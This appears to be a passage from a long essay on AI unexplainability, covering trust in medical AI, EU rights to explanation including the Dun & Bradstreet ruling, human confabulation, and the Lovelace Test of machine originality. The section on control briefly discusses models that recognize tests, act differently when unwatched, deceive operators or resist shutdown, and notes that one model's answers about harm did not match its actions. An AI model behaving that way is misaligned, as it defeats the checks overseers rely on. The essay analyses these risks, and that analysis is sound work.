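Suppose a hospital checks 3,000 of dose-AI's doses and finds no errors. It can be 95% confident that the system gets fewer than about one dose in 1,000 wrong, but only for patients like those in the check. Another hospital may have older patients or use different drugs. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Durán and Formanek also concede that a method with a good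 history in one field may become unreliable in another.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one mortgage application in 100,000 contains a fraudster's code word, a test on 10,000 applications has about a 90% chance of including none of them. If the fraudster doesn't use the code word until the tests are over, it can't appear in the test results.

An explanation can help by showing which differences between situations matter. In the pneumonia study, the readable rule about asthma revealed a danger that the networks' accuracy on past patients could not. Sending patients with asthma home would have deprived them of the intensive care that had made the predictions about them accurate.

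If a model can recognize tests, its track record may show only how it behaves when it detects signs of a test. But dose-AI isn't that kind of system, and a hospital that keeps checking its doses on its own patients has good grounds to trust it. The lack of an explanation is a stronger reason for distrust when a system is used in new conditions and nobody can tell whether they affect its performance.

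### Control without a full explanation

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. Unexplainability seems to support this conclusion, since people who can't understand a system may not know what to correct or whether a correction worked.

But being able to explain something is neither sufficient nor necessary for controlling it. Meteorologists understand how hurricanes form but can't stop them, and people rode horses for thousands of years without knowing how a horse's brain works. One of Yampolskiy's examples is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If engineers give the passenger a brake that works independently of the car's neural network, the engineers need to understand only the brake to know that the car will stop.

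The same approach could make dose-AI safer. A few lines of ordinary code could block any dose above a set maximum, no matter how the network arrived at it. This would prevent the largest overdoses, though a dose below the maximum could still be wrong for a particular patient. Protecting people from an AI agent this way would be much harder, because nobody can write a short rule that recognizes every harmful plan or piece of code.

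Yampolskiy describes two approaches to controlling a superintelligence. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by confining it to a restricted environment or adding an off switch. Motivational control is the attempt to build a system with no motivation to cause harm. Capability control requires little insight into the system's reasoning, but Yampolskiy says researchers generally regard it as a temporary measure. Unexplainability is a bigger problem for motivational control, because engineers need some way to find out the system's actual goals.

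Even then, they would need to know whether the system deceives its operators, resists being switched off, or behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched, but they would not need to explain every output. A reliable way to find this out would be extremely valuable even if nobody could say why the system chose one word over another.

No such method exists yet. Comparing neurons before and after training has helped an auditor find some hidden behaviors, but the experiments on Claude Mythos 5 showed that a model's answers about harm don't always match its actions. Engineers could also fail to ask about a danger nobody has thought of. Yampolskiy warns that even a worst-case scenario may leave out such "unknown unknowns."

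Yampolskiy's argument is about an extreme case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He chooses it because anyone who could control such a system could also control easier ones. That is reasonable, but people who couldn't control it might still be able to control a medical program or a chatbot. Yampolskiy himself considers a tic-tac-toe program fully controllable.

He also sets a very high standard, writing that where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety." He has a point, because small risks add up. If an AI system had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance over a century would be nearly 10%. But if better methods cut the yearly risk to one in 100,000, the chance over a century would fall to about 0.1%, even without complete control or a complete explanation. Partial control is therefore still valuable,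 although unexplainability makes it harder to guarantee that people will stay in control.

### Who answers for the result

Some medical ethicists worry about a responsibility gap. They argue that a doctor can't be responsible for a mistaken diagnosis by an algorithm she doesn't understand. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding how the scanners work.

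The comparison isn't exact, because engineers understand MRI scanners, whereas nobody fully understands a large neural network. Lithium is a closer parallel. Psychiatrists have prescribed it for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still don't fully know why it works. A psychiatrist is nevertheless responsible for choosing it, setting the dose and ordering the blood tests that show whether the dose is safe. Similarly, a doctor who uses an opaque algorithm can be held responsible for checking whether it has been tested on patients like hers and for not ignoring signs that it is wrong.

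Someone who doesn't know why an AI system turned her down can't easily show that the decision was mistaken. European law addresses this with a right to an explanation, but no one could fulfill that right if AI decisions were impossible to explain.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a 10-euro-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how that firm had reached its result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them without human involvement.

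Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and disclosed little. It said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent CK suggested that her credit was very good. This didn't explain why it had told the phone company that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the case, the court says that the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision." The judgment, C-203/22, sets these requirements:

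- The company must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.
- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.
- If the company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

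The court therefore asks for a kind of explanation that the impossibility arguments do not rule out. Yampolskiy's argument and Suzuki and Wang's theorem are about accounts that are both short and complete. The court wants a short, true account of what the company actually did, and regards a complete list of steps as a failure to explain.

The judgment also suggests that, in a case like CK's, it may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a mortgage applicant's debts take 6 points off her score, her missed payments take off 4, and everything else adds 5. Her total is −5, and the lender refuses anyone below zero. Without the missed payments she would have scored −1 and still been refused, but without the debts she would have scored 1 and got the loan. A lender with a neural network can get the same information without reading the network's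 weights, by changing one fact at a time and running the network again.

This method has limits. Several different changes might each reverse a decision, and the lender could mention only the least embarrassing one. A list of such changes also might not reveal a general principle. In the worst case, the decision results from so many small influences that no short and accurate account of it exists. The court doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, so a lender in that position might have to use a simpler model, as the insurance company did voluntarily when it chose readable rules.

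### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Article 86, as reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. If the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

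Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when a human makes the final decision, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, its practical impact will probably be limited, partly because of the existing GDPR right.

Article 86 falls under the AI Act's general start date of August 2, 2026, but it depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the EU postponed those rules in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law, they will apply to the systems covered by Article 86 from December 2, 2027. The right will probably have little effect before then.

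Article 86 may not cover every system after that date either. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a rule that exempts high-risk systems already in use on the start date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. A bank that keeps an old credit-scoring system unchanged might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one.

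Article 86 requires an even less complete explanation than the court did. An organization could tell an applicant that a system ranked her in the bottom tenth, mainly because of a gap in her employment history, and that a manager then rejected her without reading her application. If this were true, she would learn a good deal about the system's role and what to contest, without an explanation of the whole network.

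Suzuki and Wang advise public institutions and companies to assume that explanations of AI will never be completely faithful, and to design their rules accordingly. Developers may also explain a system with a simpler stand-in model. This advice is compatible with both European laws. But regulators should not treat the theorem as an excuse for false explanations. CK complained because the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her pointed to the opposite result from the one that cost her the contract, not because it left out some details.

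### Whether people are black boxes too

A bank accepts the reasons its human loan officers give for their decisions without asking for records of their brain activity. Psychologists have found that such reasons can be wrong even when people give them sincerely.

The classic evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 people in a store picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

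In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to make them think of a particular product later. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to prompt the detergent Tide. Memorizing such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

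Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their choices from common beliefs about what influences people, instead of observing those causes. Such an inference can be right if the true cause is also plausible. In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned what the stocking experiment shows. People may have looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to favor the last pair they examined. If so, position affected their choice only indirectly, and they were partly right to deny that it was their reason.

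Experiments on "choice blindness" avoid this difficulty by asking people to explain choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues described the first in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

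People noticed 13% of the swaps immediately, and no more than 26% even when counting those who later said they had suspected something. They explained the swapped choices about as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. One person claimed to have chosen a woman partly because of her earrings, but the woman they had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

Similar results occur with moral opinions, which matter more to most people than a choice between strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reported a survey of 160 people. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements, and a hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original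 opinion at least once.

These experiments show that people can give a fluent and sincere explanation that has nothing to do with what they actually chose, though not that people are usually wrong about their reasons. Claude's account of carrying the 1 and the chains of thought that omit a decisive hint have the same weakness.

### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue that demanding to see an algorithm's inner workings is a double standard, because nobody demands this of a judge or a doctor. People justify their actions to one another by citing beliefs, aims and considerations. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should provide similar explanations, and that rules requiring more could set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

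This is a good reply to anyone who rejects AI because its explanations are incomplete, since human explanations are incomplete too. But there can be good reasons to ask more of an algorithm. A flaw in a widely used model can affect millions of people, while one loan officer's prejudice affects only her own applicants. Investigators can also rerun a model a thousand times with small changes, and it isn't unfair to demand that test of an algorithm just because it would be impossible with a person.

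Uwe Peters makes a different objection in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022). He argues that when people give a reason for a decision, they often adjust their later behavior to fit it. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she refuses everyone with three missed payments. She may be mistaken about why she refused this applicant, but she is now expected to follow the rule she stated, and colleagues can complain if she approves a friend with the same record. Her explanation can therefore still help people predict her later decisions.

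A later choice-blindness study, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), supports Peters. Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of the participants' answers about political issues. Participants' opinions moved toward the false answers and were still different a week later. The change was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for the false answers.

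A program that explains a bank's neural network has no such effect, because the network will decide the same way tomorrow whatever explanation the program produces for today's decisions. The reasons a chatbot gives, by contrast, stay in the conversation and can influence its later replies there, but they normally don't affect its conversations with other people.

Algorithmic explanations can still be useful even if Peters is right, because a fixed network is consistent in a way that people often aren't. If an explanation correctly describes how the network treats missed payments, the network will keep treating them that way until somebody changes it. But people who hear a reason from a machine may wrongly assume that the machine has committed itself to acting on that reason in future.

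The organization that uses the machine can make that commitment instead. If a lender says it refused an applicant because of missed payments, a regulator can check whether it treated similar applicants the same way. The Austrian court's appointed expert proposed a check of this kind in CK's case. Dun & Bradstreet would have had to list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could test its explanation against them.

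## Whether a machine originates what its designers cannot explain

Some people argue that if a machine writes a poem or finds a brilliant move in a game, and its designers can't explain how, then the machine must have originated the result, and the credit shouldn't go to the people who built or instructed it. On this view, the lack of an explanation counts in the machine's favor, though it is a problem for someone who is refused a bank loan and wants the reasons so that she can contest them.

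In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." The passage is from *Notes by the Translator*, the long notes she added to her translation of an article about the engine. She also wrote there, in lines that Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reproduces, that the engine can follow an analysis but can't anticipate new truths, and that its role is to make available what people already know.

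### Turing's replies

Turing gave several replies to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He noted that she had not used the word "only," so a machine that can do whatever we know how to order it to do might do other things as well. He also doubted that anyone could be certain their original work had not grown from a seed a teacher planted.

Turing also replied that machines often took him by surprise. He would wrongly assume, for example, that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result. He expected critics to say that such surprises came from a creative act on his part and that the machine deserved no credit. He answered that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine.

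Turing also imagined machines that learn, and he predicted that their teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside." He thought this made it strange to insist that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

A year later, Turing (1951) went further in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk on BBC radio. If people gave a machine a program and it did something interesting that they had not anticipated, he was "inclined to say that the machine had originated something," instead of crediting all the originality to the programmers (quoted in Delacroix, 2021, *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*).

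The word "interesting" is an improvement, because a machine that prints random digits constantly does things that nobody anticipated. But both conditions concern how people see the result, namely whether it interests the audience and whether the programmers anticipated it, rather than what went on in the machine.

### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and two colleagues wanted a stricter condition than surprise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they called Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. Computers surprise people when a programmer has been careless or a component fails, but the computer hasn't originated anything in either case.

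In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, therefore proposed a test that depends on explanation. A machine A, designed by a human H, passes if it meets three conditions:

1. A produces an output.
2. The output comes from processes that A can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced the output by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

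Suppose someone gives a chatbot the sentence "The lighthouse keeper found the lamp already lit," and it writes a story in which the keeper hides this from his daughter. The story meets the first condition because it is an output. It also meets the second, since engineers can make the model write the same story again if they reuse the starting value of the random draw and fix the order in which the computer adds numbers.

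The third condition was easier to apply to the programs of 2001. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built one called Brutus, which wrote short stories about betrayal using rules and knowledge they had supplied. They could therefore explain its stories, so Brutus failed the condition. A language model has no separate knowledge base. Its engineers can say that it learned from a great deal of text and chose one token after another, but that is true of every story it writes. They can't say why the keeper in this one lies to his daughter. If an explanation of the story has to include that, the chatbot meets the third condition.

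None of the conditions requires the output to be good, so a page of nonsense would pass if nobody could explain it. In a later interview, transcribed in Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Bringsjord also required the work to be remarkable and unanticipated by anything before it.

### Everything passes, or nothing does

If the chatbot's story passes the test, so does almost any other output of a large neural network, including typing errors and refusals to answer. Bringsjord anticipated this objection in a 2020 conversation with the engineer Robert J. Marks, who directs a center that argues for human exceptionalism. In the second part, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, he said AI researchers would remind him that he had criticized their systems for being black boxes, and a black box would meet his own condition.

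In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl (2014) reports the criticism that no machine can ever pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. He writes that even systems that learn cannot pass, since one can deduce what data they needed to produce the output.

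That last step is weak. Someone who knew which texts had led to the lighthouse story would know its history, much as they could know how one weight in the nine-number network became −2. But they might still not know what the model was doing when it wrote the story.

The two objections rely on different meanings of "cannot explain." Nearly every output of a large network passes if the phrase means nobody has explained it so far, but perhaps none does if it means nobody could explain it even with unlimited time. The 2001 conditions refer to the designer's resources but don't specify how long the designer may take.

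They also don't say how detailed an explanation must be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If it must be complete, even ordinary software passes, because nobody can explain in complete detail why a long program printed 3.16 and not 3.17. A looser standard would accept the explanation that the computer took an input, processed it and gave an answer, but the same can be said of people, so by that standard nobody has ever been creative.

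Bringsjord agreed that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) made an update necessary. In the first part of his conversation with Marks, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, he suggested replacing the designers with an ideal observer who has complete knowledge of everything that went into the system. If even this observer could not explain the output, he said, the machine would be astonishing. He compared such a machine to the human brain, saying that no neuroscientist has any idea how John Updike came up with a given page of *The Witches of Eastwick*.

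This comparison uses two standards. Real neuroscientists know very little about what Updike's brain was doing, whereas an ideal observer would know the state of every cell. If the ideal observer can follow any computation, however long, no computer can pass, and neither could Updike unless his brain did something no algorithm could do. Bringsjord believes that human minds do such things, but people who disagree have no reason to accept a test that assumes it. If the observer's abilities are limited, the result depends on the limits chosen.

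### AlphaGo and simple functions

In 2020 Bringsjord answered the black-box objection mainly by arguing that neural networks learn simple functions, meaning rules that link each input to the right output. His example was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

Go is a finite game, so a program that tried every line of play to the end could find the best move in any position. Bringsjord concludes that the task is "intrinsically easy," even if nobody can follow how AlphaGo learned to approximate the answers. He says much the same about self-driving cars, because we know the car has to stay in its lane even though we may not know how the system learned to do it.

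The exhaustive program cannot be run in practice. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 10¹⁵² seconds. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Even if someone could run the program, it would show which move was best but not how AlphaGo chose its move, which is what the third condition is about. In effect, Bringsjord adds a fourth condition, that nobody knows an algorithm for the task.

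The new condition would exclude mathematical proofs as well as moves in games. In the 2022 interview, Bringsjord said he would accept a contribution at the frontiers of mathematics or logic instead of a novel. But a simple algorithm can prove any theorem that has a proof. It goes through all possible texts in order of length and runs a proof checker, such as Lean, on each one. The algorithm is hopelessly slow, like the one for Go, but it would eventually have found the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that OpenAI released in November 2026. If AlphaGo's moves don't count because a slow algorithm could have found them, then that disproof and the theorems of human mathematicians don't count either.

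Bringsjord could reply that we know in advance that a search through Go will end, whereas someone searching for a proof of an open conjecture doesn't know whether one exists. That difference between the tasks is real, but it has nothing to do with whether anyone can explain the machine.

### Once machines write stories

Bringsjord told Marks that "a novel that's of the right sort" would get his attention, provided nobody had stored the novel or parts of it in the machine beforehand. He admired how Flannery O'Connor needs only two or three sentences in *The Violent Bear It Away* to make readers feel what a character feels. He said we have no algorithm for producing such sentences.

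In the interview, which Mind Matters published in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, he was confident that machines were nowhere near this. He said that no machine could turn one sentence into a coherent, somewhat gripping story of 500 words, except perhaps by plagiarism. He also gave a puzzle: Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, so how many more do they need to reach the seventh prime number? He said a machine had "no chance" of giving both the answer (nine, because the seventh prime is 17) and the reason. Chatbots can now write such a story and solve such a puzzle in seconds.

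His answer about simple functions doesn't cover their stories. A language model's training task is easy to describe as predicting the next token, but nobody can write down the function the model has learned.

By 2022 Bringsjord had a different reason for excluding black boxes. He said we know what is inside them because engineers set up the learning process and chose the data, and "it was old data." But engineers know this much about every neural network, including those whose outputs they can't explain. Learning from old data also doesn't make a story unoriginal, since O'Connor learned to write from existing books too.

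Two of his other requirements are easier to defend because people can check them. They can search the training text for matching passages to see whether a model copied its novel, and they can examine the record of how the novel was produced to rule out a hidden human author. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much people steered its work on the Hirsch conjecture, so outsiders can't do the second check for that work. Both checks help explain how a work was produced. A critic needs at least that kind of explanation to tell whether a machine originated a novel, and the lack of one doesn't help the critic decide.

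### Lovelace 2.0

Riedl's own test has no condition about explanation. R&D World's *Alternative to Turing Test Proposed* (2014) reports that he complained the original Lovelace test had no clear or measurable parameters. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) also describes the original as insightful but "rather abstract."

In Lovelace 2.0, a human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints. In Riedl's example, the evaluator asks for a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is a story and meets every constraint. A referee can veto combinations that would be unrealistic for an average person. The story doesn't have to be better than an unskilled amateur's.

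Evaluators can also use the test to compare machines. Each evaluator starts with a single constraint and adds more one at a time until the machine fails. Suppose a machine fails with 4 constraints for one evaluator, 6 for another and 11 for a third. Riedl's formula averages these numbers, which gives a score of 7. He describes the score as the average number of challenges passed, but that would be 6, since the machine passed 3, 5 and 10. The slip adds one to every score, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

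Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass. Most needed people to describe the story's world in advance, and even those that could gather this knowledge themselves couldn't handle complex constraints. Today's chatbots can easily write the story about the talking cat.

The test measures an ability, so its result doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain the machine. For the same reason, it can't show who originated the story. The evaluator in Riedl's example supplied the aliens and the cat, and a program that looked up a stock plot and filled in the names might satisfy a lenient evaluator.

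High scores on creativity tests also don't show that a machine originates its ideas. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* describes a study in which models such as GPT-4, now several generations old, scored higher than the average person but well below highly creative people. The study used the Divergent Association Task, in which people list words that are as unrelated as possible. A program that picked words at random from a dictionary would probably do well too, though most people wouldn't consider it an author.

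### Surprise without originality

Sylvie Delacroix, who works on the philosophy of law and technology, thinks Turing was wrong to replace Lovelace's word "originate" with "surprise." A rainbow may surprise someone, though nobody originated it. A friend may come up with an original theorem and surprise nobody because they all know she is talented. Surprise is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for originality. Delacroix lists the Lovelace Test among the accounts that share Turing's focus on what an audience can work out.

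She calls a surprise trivial if we merely failed to predict something, as Turing did with his voltages, and non-trivial if it makes us rethink how we understand ourselves or the world. She calls it "co-produced" if it results partly from someone's effort to be original. A program that calculates possible crystal structures might produce one that makes chemists rethink their theories. Their surprise would be non-trivial but not co-produced, since the program made no effort to be original.

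For Delacroix, that effort involves interpreting what other people expect and then challenging it in a way they can still understand. She adds that a person has originated something only if it has a future, for instance because other people take it up. A mother can't predict her toddler's next dance, and the dance may be new, but normally nothing comes of it.

The examples of the rainbow and the theorem are convincing, and they count against unexplainability as a test of origination as much as they count against surprise. Rainbows had no originator even when nobody could explain them. The friend's theorem is still hers if she can explain every step that led her to it.

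Delacroix's account is harder to apply to a language model than to a program that calculates crystals or plays Go. A language model learns from text in which people express their expectations, and a user can ask it for a sonnet that breaks the rules but is still recognizably a sonnet. Explanations of what the model computes would help to show whether it interprets those expectations or only produces text that looks as if it does.

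### Poets who cannot explain their poems

People have long associated great art with an inability to explain it. In Plato's dialogue *Ion*, Socrates questions Ion, who recites Homer for a living. Ion can talk brilliantly about Homer but nods off when anyone mentions another poet. Socrates reasons that if Ion had a real skill, it would work for other poets too, so a god must be speaking through him, as one does through poets. The Muse inspires the poet, the poet inspires the reciter and the reciter inspires the audience, like a magnet that holds up a chain of iron rings.

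Socrates gives someone else the credit for the poet's work because the poet can't explain it. Under the Lovelace Test, the machine similarly gets the credit when its designer can't explain the work. But a chatbot can't reliably explain its own poems either, so by Socrates' reasoning the credit would pass to whoever speaks through it, perhaps the people who wrote its training text.

Immanuel Kant credited artists with originating work they couldn't explain. In section 46 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he defines genius as a natural gift through which nature gives the rule to art, and says that a genius doesn't know how the ideas for his work came to him. In the next section he contrasts Newton, who could show everyone each step that led to his discoveries, with Homer, who couldn't. Kant concludes that even the greatest scientific discoverer differs only in degree from a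 hardworking imitator. Few people would accept this about Newton, who surely originated his theory of gravity even though he could explain how he reached it.

Some artists also claim they can explain their work. In an 1846 essay, Edgar Allan Poe described how he wrote "The Raven." He first settled on a length of about 100 lines, then on sadness as the tone, then on a one-word refrain with a long "o" and an "r," which led him to "Nevermore." Many readers doubt this account, but nobody thinks the poem would be any less his if it were true.

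Work that nobody can explain isn't necessarily a work of genius, even if all geniuses are unable to explain their work. The lack of an explanation could still be evidence of genius if it were more common among great works than among poor ones. But at present nobody can fully explain any of a language model's outputs, whether its best poem, its worst poem or a shopping list, so the lack of an explanation can't help anyone tell them apart. The same is true of people. Neuroscientists can't explain how Updike's brain produced a page of a novel or a spelling mistake.

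Kant did not think that being unexplained was enough to make something a work of genius. He wrote that there can be original nonsense, so the products of genius must also be models for others. In *A New Look at Kant's Genius*, Vidmar Jovanović discusses two accounts of genius that Kant gave. On the first, genius supplies only "rich material," and the artist needs a trained talent to give it form. On the second, genius also includes finding the right expression. Vidmar Jovanović argues for a version of the second, in which genius includes the capacity to develop taste.

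Kant's artists make choices, even if they can't explain where their ideas come from. He calls art "production through freedom" and describes finding the right form as "a slow and painstaking improvement." An artist who has an idea still has to judge it, reject it or work on it. To compare a machine with a Kantian genius, we would have to find out whether anything in the machine serves the same function as that judgment.

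### A die, a volcano, a move and a poem

Suppose an engineer builds a machine that throws a die and prints the result. She can't explain why it printed a four rather than a two, and the result isn't a hardware error. Whether the machine passes the Lovelace Test depends on whether it must be able to repeat the process of throwing a die, which it can do, or the result of four, which it can't produce at will.

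*Does ChatGPT Pass the Creativity Test?* (Mind Matters, 2023) uses 100 coin flips to show that novelty isn't enough for creativity. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 flips. If eight billion people had each produced one every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them had produced a given sequence would be less than 1%. The sequence someone gets from 100 flips is therefore almost certainly new, and nobody can explain why it came up, but it isn't creative.

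Requiring the machine to repeat its output as well as its process would exclude the die, but it would also exclude any system that uses true randomness, even one that carefully selected only the good ones from its random outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry, that the test rules out "by fiat" creativity that uses randomizing devices.

Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any 16-digit number with another. The answers weren't random, and he could have explained them all, but he defied anyone to learn enough from them to predict new ones. If he had lost his notes and forgotten the program, nobody could have explained the answers easily, but the machine would have been doing exactly what it did before. He also observed that most programs we could put into a computer would make it do something we couldn't make sense of, or would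 regard as completely random. He thought intelligent behavior departs only slightly from the disciplined behavior of ordinary computation.

The Lovelace Test doesn't apply to a volcano, because a volcano has no designer, but an argument that infers authorship from ignorance alone would. In 1963 an eruption off Iceland produced an interesting new island, Surtsey, that nobody had anticipated. Even if people had known nothing about magma, they would have had no reason to call the volcano the island's author. Kant similarly argues that we may call a honeycomb a work of art only by analogy, because bees don't base their work on any thought of their own.

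AlphaGo's move 37, in the second game against Lee, is a better candidate. It went against what expert players believed about good play but turned out to be strong. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, said the program had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. Its designers could therefore explain part of what happened. One network, trained at first on human games, gave the move a very low probability, but AlphaGo chose it because its search and its estimates of who would win favored it. The designers couldn't say what features of the position made those estimates so high.

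Delacroix calls move 37 "generative" but denies that AlphaGo originated anything. She argues that it was one of the many moves the rules allow, and that it mattered only because Go experts saw that it challenged their assumptions. But the rules also allowed Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, and experts had to recognize its quality too. People readily credit that move to Lee. Turing's remark about surprise applies here, since the audience does the same work whoever makes the move. Move 37 also had the kind of later effect that Delacroix asks for, because it changed how experts understood the game.

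Her remaining point is that AlphaGo did not try to interpret or challenge what Go players expected. This is true and a good reason not to treat AlphaGo as an artist. It is less clear that it is a reason to say the move originated with someone else, since Lee was presumably also just trying to win. The designers built a system that could find strong moves, but none of them thought of this one. It is reasonable to say that AlphaGo originated the move in a limited sense, because it selected the move by weighing alternatives that no person had weighed for it. That claim rests on what people know about how AlphaGo works, and would be stronger if they knew more.

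In the last case, a language model writes a poem today, and a year from now researchers work out how it did so. If the Lovelace Test defines origination, the model originates the poem this year but not next year, though neither the poem nor how it was written has changed. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit would also have stopped being original when he analyzed how it worked.

A defender of the test could say that it only provides evidence, so researchers who explained the poem would be correcting the mistaken belief that the model had originated it. But that would depend on what they found. If the model had taken a forgotten poem from its training text and replaced a few words, it would lose credit. If it had prepared several endings, as models seem to prepare rhymes, and had kept the one that gave the opening line a second meaning, it would have a better claim to credit than before. Both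 discoveries would explain the poem, so an explanation as such can't be what takes the credit away.

### Whether an explanation makes a work seem less creative

Turing noticed that explaining how a machine does something can make it seem less impressive. He wrote that if someone describes a method by which a machine could do something supposedly beyond it, listeners tend to think that the method "is really rather base," whatever it is, because it must be mechanical. In an earlier report, from 1948, he suggested that two people could disagree about whether the same machine was intelligent because one of them had found out the rules of its behavior.

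Turing also compared the mind to an onion. When we can explain a mental function mechanically, we decide that it isn't the real mind and strip it off like a skin, then find another skin beneath it. We may eventually reach the real mind, or the last skin may have nothing in it. Someone who treats creativity this way will never find a machine creative, because they stop counting a function as creative once they understand it. They would have to apply the same rule to people as neuroscience advances.

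Experiments have tested the related effect of telling people who made a work. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) reviews several. In one from 2020, people rated paintings higher for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the researchers presented them as human-made, though the effects were small. In 2018 another team found a similar bias against computer art and attributed it mainly to the belief that machines have limited creative abilities. In a 2019 study, however, people rated human-made works higher for composition, expression and aesthetic value regardless of which maker the researchers named, so some of the difference may lie in the pictures themselves.

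In Gajewska's own study, 46 Polish students with a background in cognitive or computer science rated AI-generated images about as highly as human works. Under some conditions, they did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

The 2020 result for novelty is the most relevant here because the label changed people's ratings, even though how new a painting is compared with earlier paintings doesn't depend on who made it. People learned nothing from the label about how the AI worked, so these studies can't show whether explaining the process would lower the ratings further or raise them.

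In a direct test, researchers would tell all participants that an AI wrote a poem. One group would then read an accurate account of how the model produced the poem's images and rhymes, and another would read an equally long account of something irrelevant, such as the computer's cooling system. Both groups would rate the poem's originality. The researchers would repeat the procedure with a human poem and its author's drafts, to see whether explanations affect the ratings of AI and human poems differently.

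If people rated a machine's output lower after it was explained to them, that would not show that the machine had originated less. People who learn how a magic trick works are usually less impressed by it, but the magician who invented it deserves as much credit as before.

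## Who is the author when nobody can trace the path from prompt to output

AlphaGo may have originated move 37 in a limited sense, but few people would call it an author. An author is someone whose choices a work expresses, and who can take credit and answer for them. With AI pictures, poems and songs, the person who typed the prompt is usually another candidate for the credit.

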